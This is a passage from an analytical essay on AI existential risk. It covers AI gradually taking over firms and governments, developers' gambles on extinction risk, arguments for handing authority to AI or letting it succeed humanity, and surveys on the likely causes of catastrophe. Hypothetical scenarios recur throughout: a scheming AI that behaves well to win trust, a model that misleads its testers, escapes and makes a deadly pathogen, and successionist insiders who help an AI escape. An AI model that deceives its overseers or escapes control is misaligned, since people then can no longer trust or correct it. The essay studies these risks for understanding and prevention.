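Voters can act together, which solves part of this problem. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and *Gradual Disempowerment* for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that they include only feedback loops that make matters worse, and leave out the protests, new coalitions and conflict that real societies also produce. The mere expectation that AI will take over could cause an upheaval before the technology is ready. He draws on the historian Alex Roland's idea that a technology creates an option but people decide whether to take it.

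Jedlička is right that opposition is likely. But *Gradual Disempowerment* does consider resistance, and argues that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Voters in industrial countries won limits on child labour and working hours against the wishes of many employers, but at the time employers needed workers and governments needed soldiers. AI could remove both needs, which suggests that voters have the best chance of success early on. Statistics could help them notice the change in time, and *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes tracking AI's share of the economy and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

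Politicians would have decades to respond if AI-run firms grew by 10% a year and other firms by 5%. If AI-run firms grew by 50% a year instead, they would go from 1% of the economy to half in about 13 years. A single country could remove AI-run firms' advantage at home, but its economy might then shrink relative to those of countries that did not, as in Critch's third version of the story.

Owners can act most directly, since they can order a company to keep people in charge, but they also profit most from automation. If a few owners kept real control, most people would have lost their influence, though humanity as a whole would not have. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a single measure of human influence would not show how it was distributed.

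Ownership does not guarantee lasting power. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite their initial advantage. But the aristocrats lost it to other people, whereas shareholders would lose control to their own companies only if courts stopped enforcing their rights or the companies became too complicated or too important to overrule. Some owners might also hand over authority because they thought AI deserved it or would use it better.

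Otherwise, much depends on how expensive it is to keep people in charge. Suppose that firms where people can overrule the AI start with half the market. If human control slows their growth to 5% a year while their rivals grow by 10%, their share falls to a tenth in about 47 years. If it slows their growth only to 9.9%, the same decline takes about 2,400 years, which would leave plenty of time to notice and intervene.

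## Deliberate choices: accepted gambles, handover and succession

Some people in and around the AI industry have reasons other than high costs to stop keeping people in charge of AI. Many developers believe their work could kill everyone but continue it, hoping that it won't. Supporters of handover want humanity to survive, but would give AI lasting authority over society's direction. Successionists would accept AI taking humanity's place, and some would accept human extinction as part of that. Critics often treat these positions as one, although most developers who take this risk would regard both extinction and handover as disasters.

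### A gamble with everyone's lives

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. So did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) describes as the three most cited living AI scientists.

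Signing did not imply any particular estimate of the probability of extinction. Someone could have signed because even a 0.1% chance seemed intolerable, just as governments prepare for nuclear war without thinking it likely.

Some signatories, and others in the industry, have estimated the risk. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put at 25% the chance of things going "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that the risk is not zero, without giving a figure. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said in 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was perhaps 10% or 20%. Hinton, who no longer works for an AI company, has suggested 10% within 20 years and, at another time, more than 50%. These are personal judgements about different events over different periods, so averaging them makes little sense.

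Developers' public statements may also differ from what they believe. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. Some people dismissed this as a publicity stunt for the industry. Coxon was in a position to know, but this is one person's account.

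People might go ahead with such a gamble because they believe somebody else will build the technology if they don't, or because the benefits could be enormous. The economist Charles Jones weighed the benefits against the risk in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI makes everyone about 10% richer each year, but also has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Americans' willingness to pay for safety suggests that they value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. Measured in years of consumption, the growth is worth 0.1 and the expected loss from the risk is 0.01 × 6, or 0.06, so it makes sense to continue.

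As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, the value of a year of life goes up by 0.1 for every year of growth. The gamble stops being worthwhile after *T* years, when

0.01 × (6 + 0.1*T*) = 0.1.

This gives *T* = 40. By then people would be about 55 times as rich and would have run a 33% risk of extinction.

The result depends heavily on how much people care about becoming even richer. In a version where extra wealth loses its value faster, people should stop after only four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have run an extinction risk of about 4%. Jones also finds that people should accept much bigger risks if AI would help them live longer, because they would then be weighing one danger of death against another.

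Bostrom focuses on longer lives in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive will eventually die. Suppose people have 40 years left on average and a safe superintelligence would give them 1,400. Building it would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

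This calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. A third option is to wait, which can be attractive even if only people alive today count. About 0.75% of them die each year. With a 10% risk from superintelligence, waiting a year would be worthwhile on these terms if the extra safety work cut the risk by about 0.7 percentage points. Bostrom's fuller models include such progress, and in many of them the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

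Counting future generations changes the answer much more. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

Most of the people exposed to this gamble have not consented to it as a patient consents to treatment, and their interests differ. Suppose that AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. An 80-year-old with 10 years left would gain expected years of life at any risk below 67%, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left would lose them at any risk above 25%. No single level of risk is right for both, so a laboratory that picks one decides for people who would have chosen differently.

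Defenders of the gamble can reply that delay also kills people without their consent, if AI could have cured their diseases. Governments also impose risks on people when they build roads, but voters can remove a government that builds dangerous ones, and no road could kill everyone. No electorate has approved a 10% risk of extinction. Models like those of Jones and Bostrom help people decide whether to take the gamble, but they do not give a laboratory the right to take it for them.

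### Letting AI decide for good

People who take the gamble agree surprisingly little about what they hope to gain. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the large laboratories and who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He said this was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he thought it much better than everyone dying.

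The blogger Scott Alexander defends handover with more enthusiasm in *Against Against Handover*. He describes several forms it could take, and *AI: 'Handoverism'* (Parekh, 2026) lists five, including "President Claude", "Night Watchman" and "God". Teslo thinks Alexander favours "God". If people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, Alexander would rather "let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity".

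Alexander does not think humanity should stay as it is. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes an open letter in which he warns that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". He would rather give scientists the time and money to solve the alignment problem first. *AI 2040*, a scenario he helped develop, describes such a future, in which people willingly give power to AI systems they have come to trust.

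Supporters of handover often compare it to self-driving cars, according to *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026). Once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive less. Likewise, if AI becomes better than anyone at curing diseases and preventing disasters, it may seem irrational or even unethical to keep humans in control.

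The comparison leaves out three differences. Nobody can test an AI government on a million societies the way engineers can measure the safety of self-driving cars by counting crashes. Passengers still choose where the car goes, whereas the AI in Alexander's "God" version would also choose society's goals. And people might not be able to take power back from a dangerous AI government as they could go back to driving if self-driving cars turned out to be dangerous.

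His condition that people must first be satisfied with the AI's alignment is also very hard to meet, because a scheming AI would behave well too. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. It also matters whose satisfaction counts, since a company might be satisfied when most of the world was not.

It is also unclear why the arrangement should be permanent. If the AI is as good as its supporters believe, people would lose little by keeping the power to dismiss it, and if the supporters are wrong, that power could save people. Supporters could answer that a future dictator might use the same power to remove a good AI. That danger is real, but people could reduce it by requiring a large majority and a long waiting period, as many countries do for constitutional changes.

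Teslo's main objection would apply even to a benevolent AI. She doubts that democracy would mean much in such a world, or that most of humanity would ever consent to it. Nobody has given her a satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another after AI had permanently displaced their work. She thinks even the futures people call good might preserve far less of what people love about being human than they expect.

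Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked the idea in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026. The lecture became an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which he presents as his own views and not necessarily OpenAI's. The "silent consensus" is his term for the belief that AI will take over the running of companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told the audience, "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable."

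Ball thinks they are wrong, at least about the speed. He argued that five or ten years ago, people with this belief would have expected AI as capable as today's to cause far more unemployment than it has. This is fair evidence against a quick takeover but weak evidence against a slow one, because a small share of the economy can grow for decades before anyone notices. Ball accepted that he could be wrong. He said that if autonomous AI companies started to beat human ones, we might have to give up many principles of liberalism.

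The laboratory employee who spoke to Teslo belongs to this consensus, but he expected handover and preferred it to death, whereas Alexander thinks some forms of it would be good. If the employee's view prevails, "deliberate choice" describes the outcome poorly, because the people involved would mainly be giving in to what they believed competition had made unavoidable.

### The dispute of November 2026

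On 25 November Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, according to people familiar with internal discussions. Mills wrote that many at the company held this view, while executives elsewhere were increasingly rejecting it. A slide from several years earlier, which came to light in a lawsuit, described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

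Mills also collected remarks by Amodei. In February he said of safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. In a 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps based on human values. He also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions.

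An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often spoken in favour of human control, and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Amodei wrote the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report.

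Amodei's defence depends on a distinction between governing society and completing a task. He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it will often be desirable for AI to drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a program from beginning to end. The distinction works for the remark about safety-critical cases, if people can change their minds later. It works less well for the imagined economy, because whoever distributes a society's resources has a large part in governing it. But Amodei offered that economy as one possibility, which doesn't mean he recommends it.

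The distinction could also break down over time. If AI completed every task in a finance ministry, a minister might still sign the budget but not understand it. Castro mentions the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore". Amodei seems to recognise part of this problem, because he would limit how far AI may develop its successors without human supervision.

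Other executives used stronger language. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports Amodei's complaint that rivals were repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei. Their companies sell competing products, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public only a week earlier, so all of them had a commercial reason to present themselves as being on humanity's side.

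Observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with everything else Amodei had said in public. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought readers could reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and pointed to more explicit statements by other leaders of the company.

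The argument Mowshowitz considers more important is that the companies reject handover without having another plan for superintelligence that is both stable and better. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has suggested using well-behaved AI systems to monitor the others and stop them from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz points out that this would require limiting the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to do. Mowshowitz concludes that not building superintelligence is the only plan that avoids handover and is no worse than handover.

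Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman moved partly in that direction on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. If nobody finds a way to enforce such limits, a company that sincerely rejects handover could still help bring it about.

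### Sutton's four premises

The best-known argument that AI will succeed humanity comes from Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. He set it out in four parts in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025:

1. No government or organisation represents humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
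2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented.

Premises 1 and 4 are about competition. Premises 2 and 3 are forecasts about research, although premise 3 also depends on competition, since a united humanity could decide to stop. None of the four is about value, so someone who thought succession would be the worst event in history could accept them all.

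Premise 1 is true but isn't enough for Sutton's argument, because countries can agree on a single issue without a world government, as they did in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Premise 2 is a reasonable bet, given how quickly AI has improved. Premise 3 would be false if governments found a way to enforce limits like those OpenAI now supports.

Sutton's premise 4 is the most doubtful. Intelligence is a major reason humans have far more power than gorillas, but the cleverest people rarely run countries or own the most land. Laws, armies and inherited wealth also give people power, including over those who are cleverer than they are. An AI much more intelligent than any human might get around these obstacles, but Sutton assumes that it would.

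Sutton argues separately that people should welcome the change. Humans and other living things copy themselves without fully understanding how they work, whereas people design AI. He sees this shift from copying to design as a great step in the history of the universe, and thinks humanity should be proud of bringing it about. He also compares AI systems to children, who must eventually "grow into their own beings".

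This comparison only partly supports his case. Parents may be happy to see their children surpass them, but they would not be happy if one brilliant child killed all the others. Most people also have children, or nieces and nephews, whom they already expect to inherit the world. The claim that succession is inevitable doesn't help to show that it is good, since death has so far been inevitable for everyone and few people conclude that they should hasten it.

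### Page, Verdon and Musk

Larry Page, one of Google's founders, may have held a similar view before it had a name. The physicist Max Tegmark recounts in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page argued with Musk at a party, saying that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and calling Musk a "speciesist" for putting humans first. Page has said very little about this in public, so his position is known mainly from Tegmark and from Musk, his opponent in the argument.

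Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who writes as Beff Jezos, helped to found effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. He argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours futures where "matter has adapted itself to capture more free energy" and turn it into entropy, and that the movement should help this process along. The movement has no particular loyalty to biological life. But a forest fire also turns a great deal of free energy into entropy, and that doesn't make it good. Even if Verdon is right about this tendency, he needs a separate reason why people should promote it.

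Musk seems to have changed his mind. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the operating system. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Ball read it similarly.

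The post does not say that humans should die out. Musk has also predicted that people will become like pet Labradors once superintelligence arrives, which implies that some of them will still be around. He has backed technology to link human brains to computers so that people can keep up. But he controls one of the companies trying to build superintelligence, so his remarks matter more than a professor's, even when his are ambiguous.

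### A disputed name, and why the idea spreads

Vox journalist Sigal Samuel reported on these views in 2026 under the name "AI successionism". She defines AI successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's "rightful heir". They think AI could become morally superior to humans, so they believe that holding it back, or even aligning it with human values, would be wrong. They would hand the world over to AI even if this led to human extinction.

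The philosopher Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term makes the problem look smaller than it is. Torres thinks many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but still want "posthumans" to replace the human species. These posthumans would be transformed people, for example with minds uploaded to computers, rather than separate machines. Torres calls both views pro-extinctionist and expects the main dispute to be about which kind of replacement is best.

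Torres has found a real gap. Sutton's conclusion covers augmented humans as well as AI, so the name fits his argument badly. But some of the people Torres criticises say that ordinary humans should survive alongside posthumans. Torres replies that this would not last, because posthumans would have no use for people who took up valuable resources. That may be true, and it resembles the worry that AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy. But it is a prediction, and a person can be wrong about the consequences of a plan without wanting them. Torres admits that Amodei, one of Torres's examples, would probably never say publicly that the human species should die out.

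In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) asks why successionism attracts people, whether or not it is true. Many AI developers know the arguments that their work could be catastrophic, yet they want to think of themselves as good people. It is also sad to think that machines will make human achievements obsolete. A belief that removes this discomfort is likely to spread, and successionism does so very well, because if AI is humanity's worthy heir, developers are heroes and there is nothing to mourn. Kulveit expects the pressure to adopt such beliefs to be strongest on people who work closest to advanced AI, and to grow as advanced AI approaches.

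He admits that successionism is only one way for developers to justify building AI, and not the most common. They can also tell themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible people to build it first.

A reader objected that someone could write almost the same essay about people who worry about AI, and that it is bad manners to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he has similar concerns about how ideas of doom spread. The objection is fair, since a belief can be both comforting and true. Kulveit's explanation is also untested. If it is right, successionism should be more common among people who both build AI and fear it than among equally well-informed people who only build it or only fear it.

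Kulveit briefly answers the arguments for succession in an appendix. He says successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then rely on the much bolder claim that whatever succession is likely to happen soon would be good. A wiser humanity might decide after long thought to hand the world to AI, but that would be very different from losing it in a race.

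### How common the positions are

The evidence is strongest for the gamble, because several company heads have publicly acknowledged the danger and continue to build AI. It is less clear how many of their staff see their work the same way. Teslo writes that people in San Francisco constantly discuss the probability of extinction and that many put it at 10% or more, but she is describing only the people she met.

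Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of people in AI safety support handover, and that the share is even higher inside AI companies. Ball told Axios that the silent consensus is "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", but that only some of the people who hold it think it is good. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay, and Ball works for a competitor of the company most associated with the idea. A survey would need to ask separately whether people expect AI to take charge, whether they would prefer this to the alternatives they consider realistic, and whether they want it, because someone could easily expect it and prefer it to those alternatives without wanting it.

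Successionism is probably much rarer. Teslo says it is neither popular nor common, though she has overheard people say that human extinction would be acceptable if something better followed. Critch, who co-wrote *TASRA*, wrote in 2024 that more than 5% of the AI professionals he had discussed extinction with had argued that it would be morally acceptable, and that about another 5% had argued that it would be good. He was relying on memory, and people with unusual views may be more willing to discuss them. Some may have been arguing for the sake of it. His figures are therefore better evidence that some people in the industry make these arguments than of how many do.

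### What a few successionists could do

If one AI professional in twenty wants succession, the added danger depends first on how many people have to cooperate. A laboratory with 1,000 employees would have about 50 successionists. If any employee could secretly release a dangerous model, at least one person with access would almost certainly want humanity replaced. If three randomly chosen employees had to approve every release, the chance that all three were successionists would be about 1 in 8,000 (0.05³). In a team where half the members held the view, it would be 1 in 8. People tend to recruit others who think like them, so 1 in 8 may be more realistic for some teams.

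Few people who believe that AI deserves to inherit the Earth would act on that belief. Someone can hold this view and still follow the security rules at work. Those who did act could be especially useful to an AI trying to escape, because it would not have to deceive or bribe them.

Successionists could also do harm without releasing anything, by making other laboratories less willing to stop. In the earlier stag hunt between two laboratories, stopping made sense only if the rival was at least 82% likely to stop too. A successionist rival might race whatever the others did. If a laboratory has five rivals, each with a 5% chance of being led by a successionist, the chance that none of them has such a leader is about 77%. If the payoffs are otherwise similar, this is too low, and the laboratory races although it would have preferred to stop. It would make the same decision if it suspected its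 rivals of successionism and was wrong about all of them.

However, successionists who want AI to carry on something valuable, such as curiosity or happiness, have a strong reason to be careful. Developers do not yet know how to choose an advanced AI's goals reliably, so a rushed succession could produce a system that pursues something worthless, such as filling the galaxy with paperclips. These successionists should be as worried about that outcome as anyone. The argument does not apply to those who would welcome any AI that prevailed.

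## What surveys say about the likely cause

Most surveys about AI and extinction ask only how likely extinction is. A few also ask what would cause it, but they divide the possible causes in different ways.

### Splitting the risk between scenarios

An early attempt was by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers at organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked each respondent to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to divide 100% among five scenarios and "other". Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI:

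- a single superintelligent system quickly takes over the world
- many systems that developers have accidentally trained to seek influence end up with all of it
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence

The other two were a war made worse by AI and deliberate misuse.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each scenario, and 20% for "other". But respondents disagreed strongly. Nearly nine in ten gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios, yet every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. On average, respondents were between 9 and 18 percentage points away from the mean. If they had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different answer, the average distance would have been about 28 points. Few were confident, and the median respondent rated their certainty at 2 on a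 scale from 0 to 6.

The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%. The answers predate ChatGPT and today's AI agents, so they are now mainly of historical interest. But they show that even people who worked on AI safety did not agree that a takeover by misaligned AI was the main danger.

The scenarios also overlapped. A war could count as both structural, because AI made it more likely, and deliberate, because leaders chose to fire the missiles. Clarke and his colleagues wrote rules to keep the scenarios separate. For example, the "misuse" scenario excluded any misuse in a war that AI had helped to cause. They later acknowledged that problems remained and advised readers to treat the results only as a rough guide.

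### A ranking by 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi survey from late 2025, in which 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 risks over the following five years. The experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could then change their answers. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe from each risk, both if companies and governments added no new safeguards and if they made practical, cost-effective efforts. The table shows five of the risks.

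| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |

A "catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or comparable damage to something like democracy, so these are not estimates of extinction risk. With safeguards, the experts gave environmental harm the same 12% as weapons and cyberattacks. The order of the risks is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities (17% to 26%) and competition (12% to 22%) overlap.

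The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without new safeguards, but adding these figures up would not give the overall chance of a catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. If the other risks caused a catastrophe only when dangerous capabilities did too, it would be 22%, the highest estimate for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues think the outcomes are probably correlated, but they did not ask the experts for a combined estimate.

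The ranking gives little information about what would cause a catastrophe. "Dangerous capabilities", which has the highest figure, covers harm by criminals, misaligned AI and malfunctioning systems. Competition has its own row, but it mostly causes harm by making the other risks worse.

Safeguards more than halve the estimate for competition, but the experts had to assume that companies and governments would make the effort to put them in place. Competition is one of the main reasons they might not, so the lower estimate may not mean that the problem is relatively easy to fix.

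The experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, but thought that developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies were the most responsible for dealing with the risks. Saeri and colleagues call this a moral hazard, because the people who decide how careful to be would not suffer most of the harm. A developer that slows down also loses business, while everyone shares the benefit. In their written comments, the experts mentioned racing and the advantage of being first as reasons why the worst risks persist, so they evidently held developers responsible even though they also saw structural causes.

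These experts may be more worried than most. Many volunteered, and they rated severity only for risks in their own areas of expertise. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but those were for a much larger catastrophe, one that kills at least 800 million people.

### How the question changes the answer

The best-known survey of AI researchers, led by Grace, was answered in October 2023 by 2,778 people, 15% of those invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

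Another group of respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting specifically from "human inability to control" advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The two estimates are inconsistent, because any catastrophe that results from losing control of AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI. The inconsistency is unlikely to be a fluke, since a smaller survey in 2022 produced the same two medians. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. If researchers asked separately about loss of control, misuse, racing and accidents, the answers might well add up to more than the estimate for the total risk.

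People also give different answers when they can choose their own worries. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3% of researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, while 11% named malicious use. This is compatible with Grace's survey, since someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud that is happening now. But the wording of a survey can also affect who takes part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to answer Grace's survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an existential-risk perspective.

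In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that they wanted their field to spend considerably more effort on preventing people from using AI to seize power, and slightly less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI. This doesn't necessarily show that they considered the first danger more likely, since they may have thought it was more neglected. One critic also complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views and recommended essays that argued for this priority.

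### What 241 language models answered

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) surveyed 241 language models from 33 developers. On 6 November 2026 he sent them the general question from Grace's survey, word for word. He also asked each model to choose the most likely main cause from the four that Hendrycks and colleagues had listed. He repeated every query five times and randomly changed the order of the causes.

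The median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers about the cause varied even less.

| Main cause | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Loss of control over AI | 88% |
| Competition | 10% |
| Organisational failure | 1% |
| Malicious use | Almost none |

More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Newer models' estimates were closer together but not higher. Longer reasoning barely changed a model's best guess but raised the upper end of its plausible range.

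These answers probably reflect what people have written. Language models learn from human text, which may well include Grace's question and the published results. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk suggests that the models give something like an average of human opinion, modified by their developers' further training. This would explain why their answers varied only about a fifth as much as the human researchers' answers, since averages vary less than the opinions behind them.

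The same explanation may apply to the models' answers about the cause. Clarke and his colleagues noted in 2021 that most discussion of existential risk from AI was about misaligned systems taking control. A model trained on this discussion would probably name loss of control as the cause, whether or not the discussion was right. Agreement among 241 models is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who had each studied the question, because the models may all have learned from the same discussion.

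Kauk thinks the more expensive models might have information about their own abilities that the cheaper ones lack, but he says his results do not show this. He suggests testing whether models trained without the published estimates still produce similar ones. His study cost only about $35 in queries, so it is easy to repeat as new models appear, but training models for this test would cost much more.

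Loss of control included cases in which an AI pursues a flawed objective, so the models' 1% for organisational failure does not cover all accidents.

### Counting published risks

The latest version of *The AI risk repository*, from March 2026, collects 1,725 risks from 74 published classifications and codes them by cause where there was enough information. It lists 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. For the rest, the intent was not clearly specified.

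The repository counts how often authors discuss a risk, so it doesn't show that a catastrophe is equally likely to be deliberate or accidental. Libraries hold far more books about murder than about falls, though falls kill more people. Only 7% of the classifications mention risks from many AI systems interacting, such as those in Critch and Russell's production web. This means that few authors have included such risks, not that they are improbable. The compilers say they could not capture the likelihood or severity of the risks, or how the risks interact.

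The compilers also use "intentional" in an unusual sense, for any risk that is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. A factory that knowingly pollutes a river to save money would therefore cause intentional harm, even if its owners would prefer a clean river. The goal may also be an AI's own, so if an AI deceives people to gain power, that could count as intentional even if no human wanted it.

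### One catastrophe, three causes

Suppose a laboratory cuts its safety tests short to launch before a rival. An engineer notices that the new model misleads its testers, but her report goes to a manager who has just left, and nobody else reads it. The model later escapes and takes control of enough laboratories and factories to make a pathogen that kills everyone. Competition, organisational failure and loss of control all contribute to this outcome, and humanity would have survived if any one of them had been absent.

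Kauk told the models that causes can interact but required them to choose exactly one. If competition led to loss of control, two people could agree on every detail of what would happen and still give different answers, one choosing competition because it came first and the other choosing loss of control because it came last. One respondent to the February survey described this combination, writing that "competition between companies and countries means we build superintelligence", which humans would then be unable to control.

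Having respondents choose only one cause can also make a cause look much less important than it is. If the main causes of 100 possible catastrophes had the same shares as in the models' answers, loss of control would be the main cause of 88 and competition the main cause of 10. If competition was also necessary for 80 of the 88, removing it would prevent 90 of the 100 catastrophes, although it was the main cause of only 10.

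Different kinds of harm can also make each other worse. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that institutions that depend on AI may be less able to protect people from a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe may speed up humanity's loss of control. Researchers could account for such combinations by asking how far the total risk would fall if each cause alone were absent. The answers could add up to more than 100%, and in the laboratory example they would add up to 300%.

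### What more answers could settle

The existing surveys are good evidence that experts disagree about the cause and that some people who study AI take extinction seriously. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen, because nobody has a track record of predicting events like this. Surveying more people would measure average opinion more precisely but would not correct a mistake that most of them share.

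Some of the disagreement is about values rather than facts. Saeri and colleagues think that better evidence could largely settle who is exposed to which risks, but that who is responsible depends mainly on values.

None of the surveys offered planned succession as a cause, or distinguished a laboratory that knowingly took a risk from one that thought its system was safe. Adding these options would be simple. Researchers could also ask respondents for predictions that can be checked within a year, such as what share of serious AI incidents investigators will trace to badly configured tests. Accurate predictions would be a modest reason to give someone's views on the likely cause of extinction more weight, since extinction may not come about in the same way as smaller incidents.

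## What each explanation implies for prevention

Removing any one necessary cause would prevent a catastrophe, so people can agree on some measures while disagreeing about the main cause. But a measure that works well against one cause may do nothing about another, or may make it worse.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three chances to stop a disaster. People can prevent it from starting, respond before it becomes global, or make sure that enough of them survive to rebuild. The chance that a particular danger leads to extinction is then

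*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*.

Here *c* is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction.

If *c* is 20%, *g* is 50% and *e* is 10%, then *p* is 1%. Halving any one of the three halves *p*. Cutting *c* by five percentage points reduces *p* by a quarter, but cutting *g* by five points reduces it by only a tenth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to ask which probability their money could halve the most times. For asteroids, they would fund deflection and secure food supplies but spend little on the stage in between, because a large impact would do global damage at once. With a large enough budget, it is usually best to spend on all three layers, because the cheapest improvements to each soon run out.

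How much the last layer of defence helps depends on the cause. An accidental pandemic might never reach a submarine crew or an isolated people, but an attacker who wants to kill everyone can look for the shelters. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say such attackers include an AI that kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. Protection against an AI like that depends mostly on prevention. Shelters are also little use against disempowerment, which may not kill anyone.

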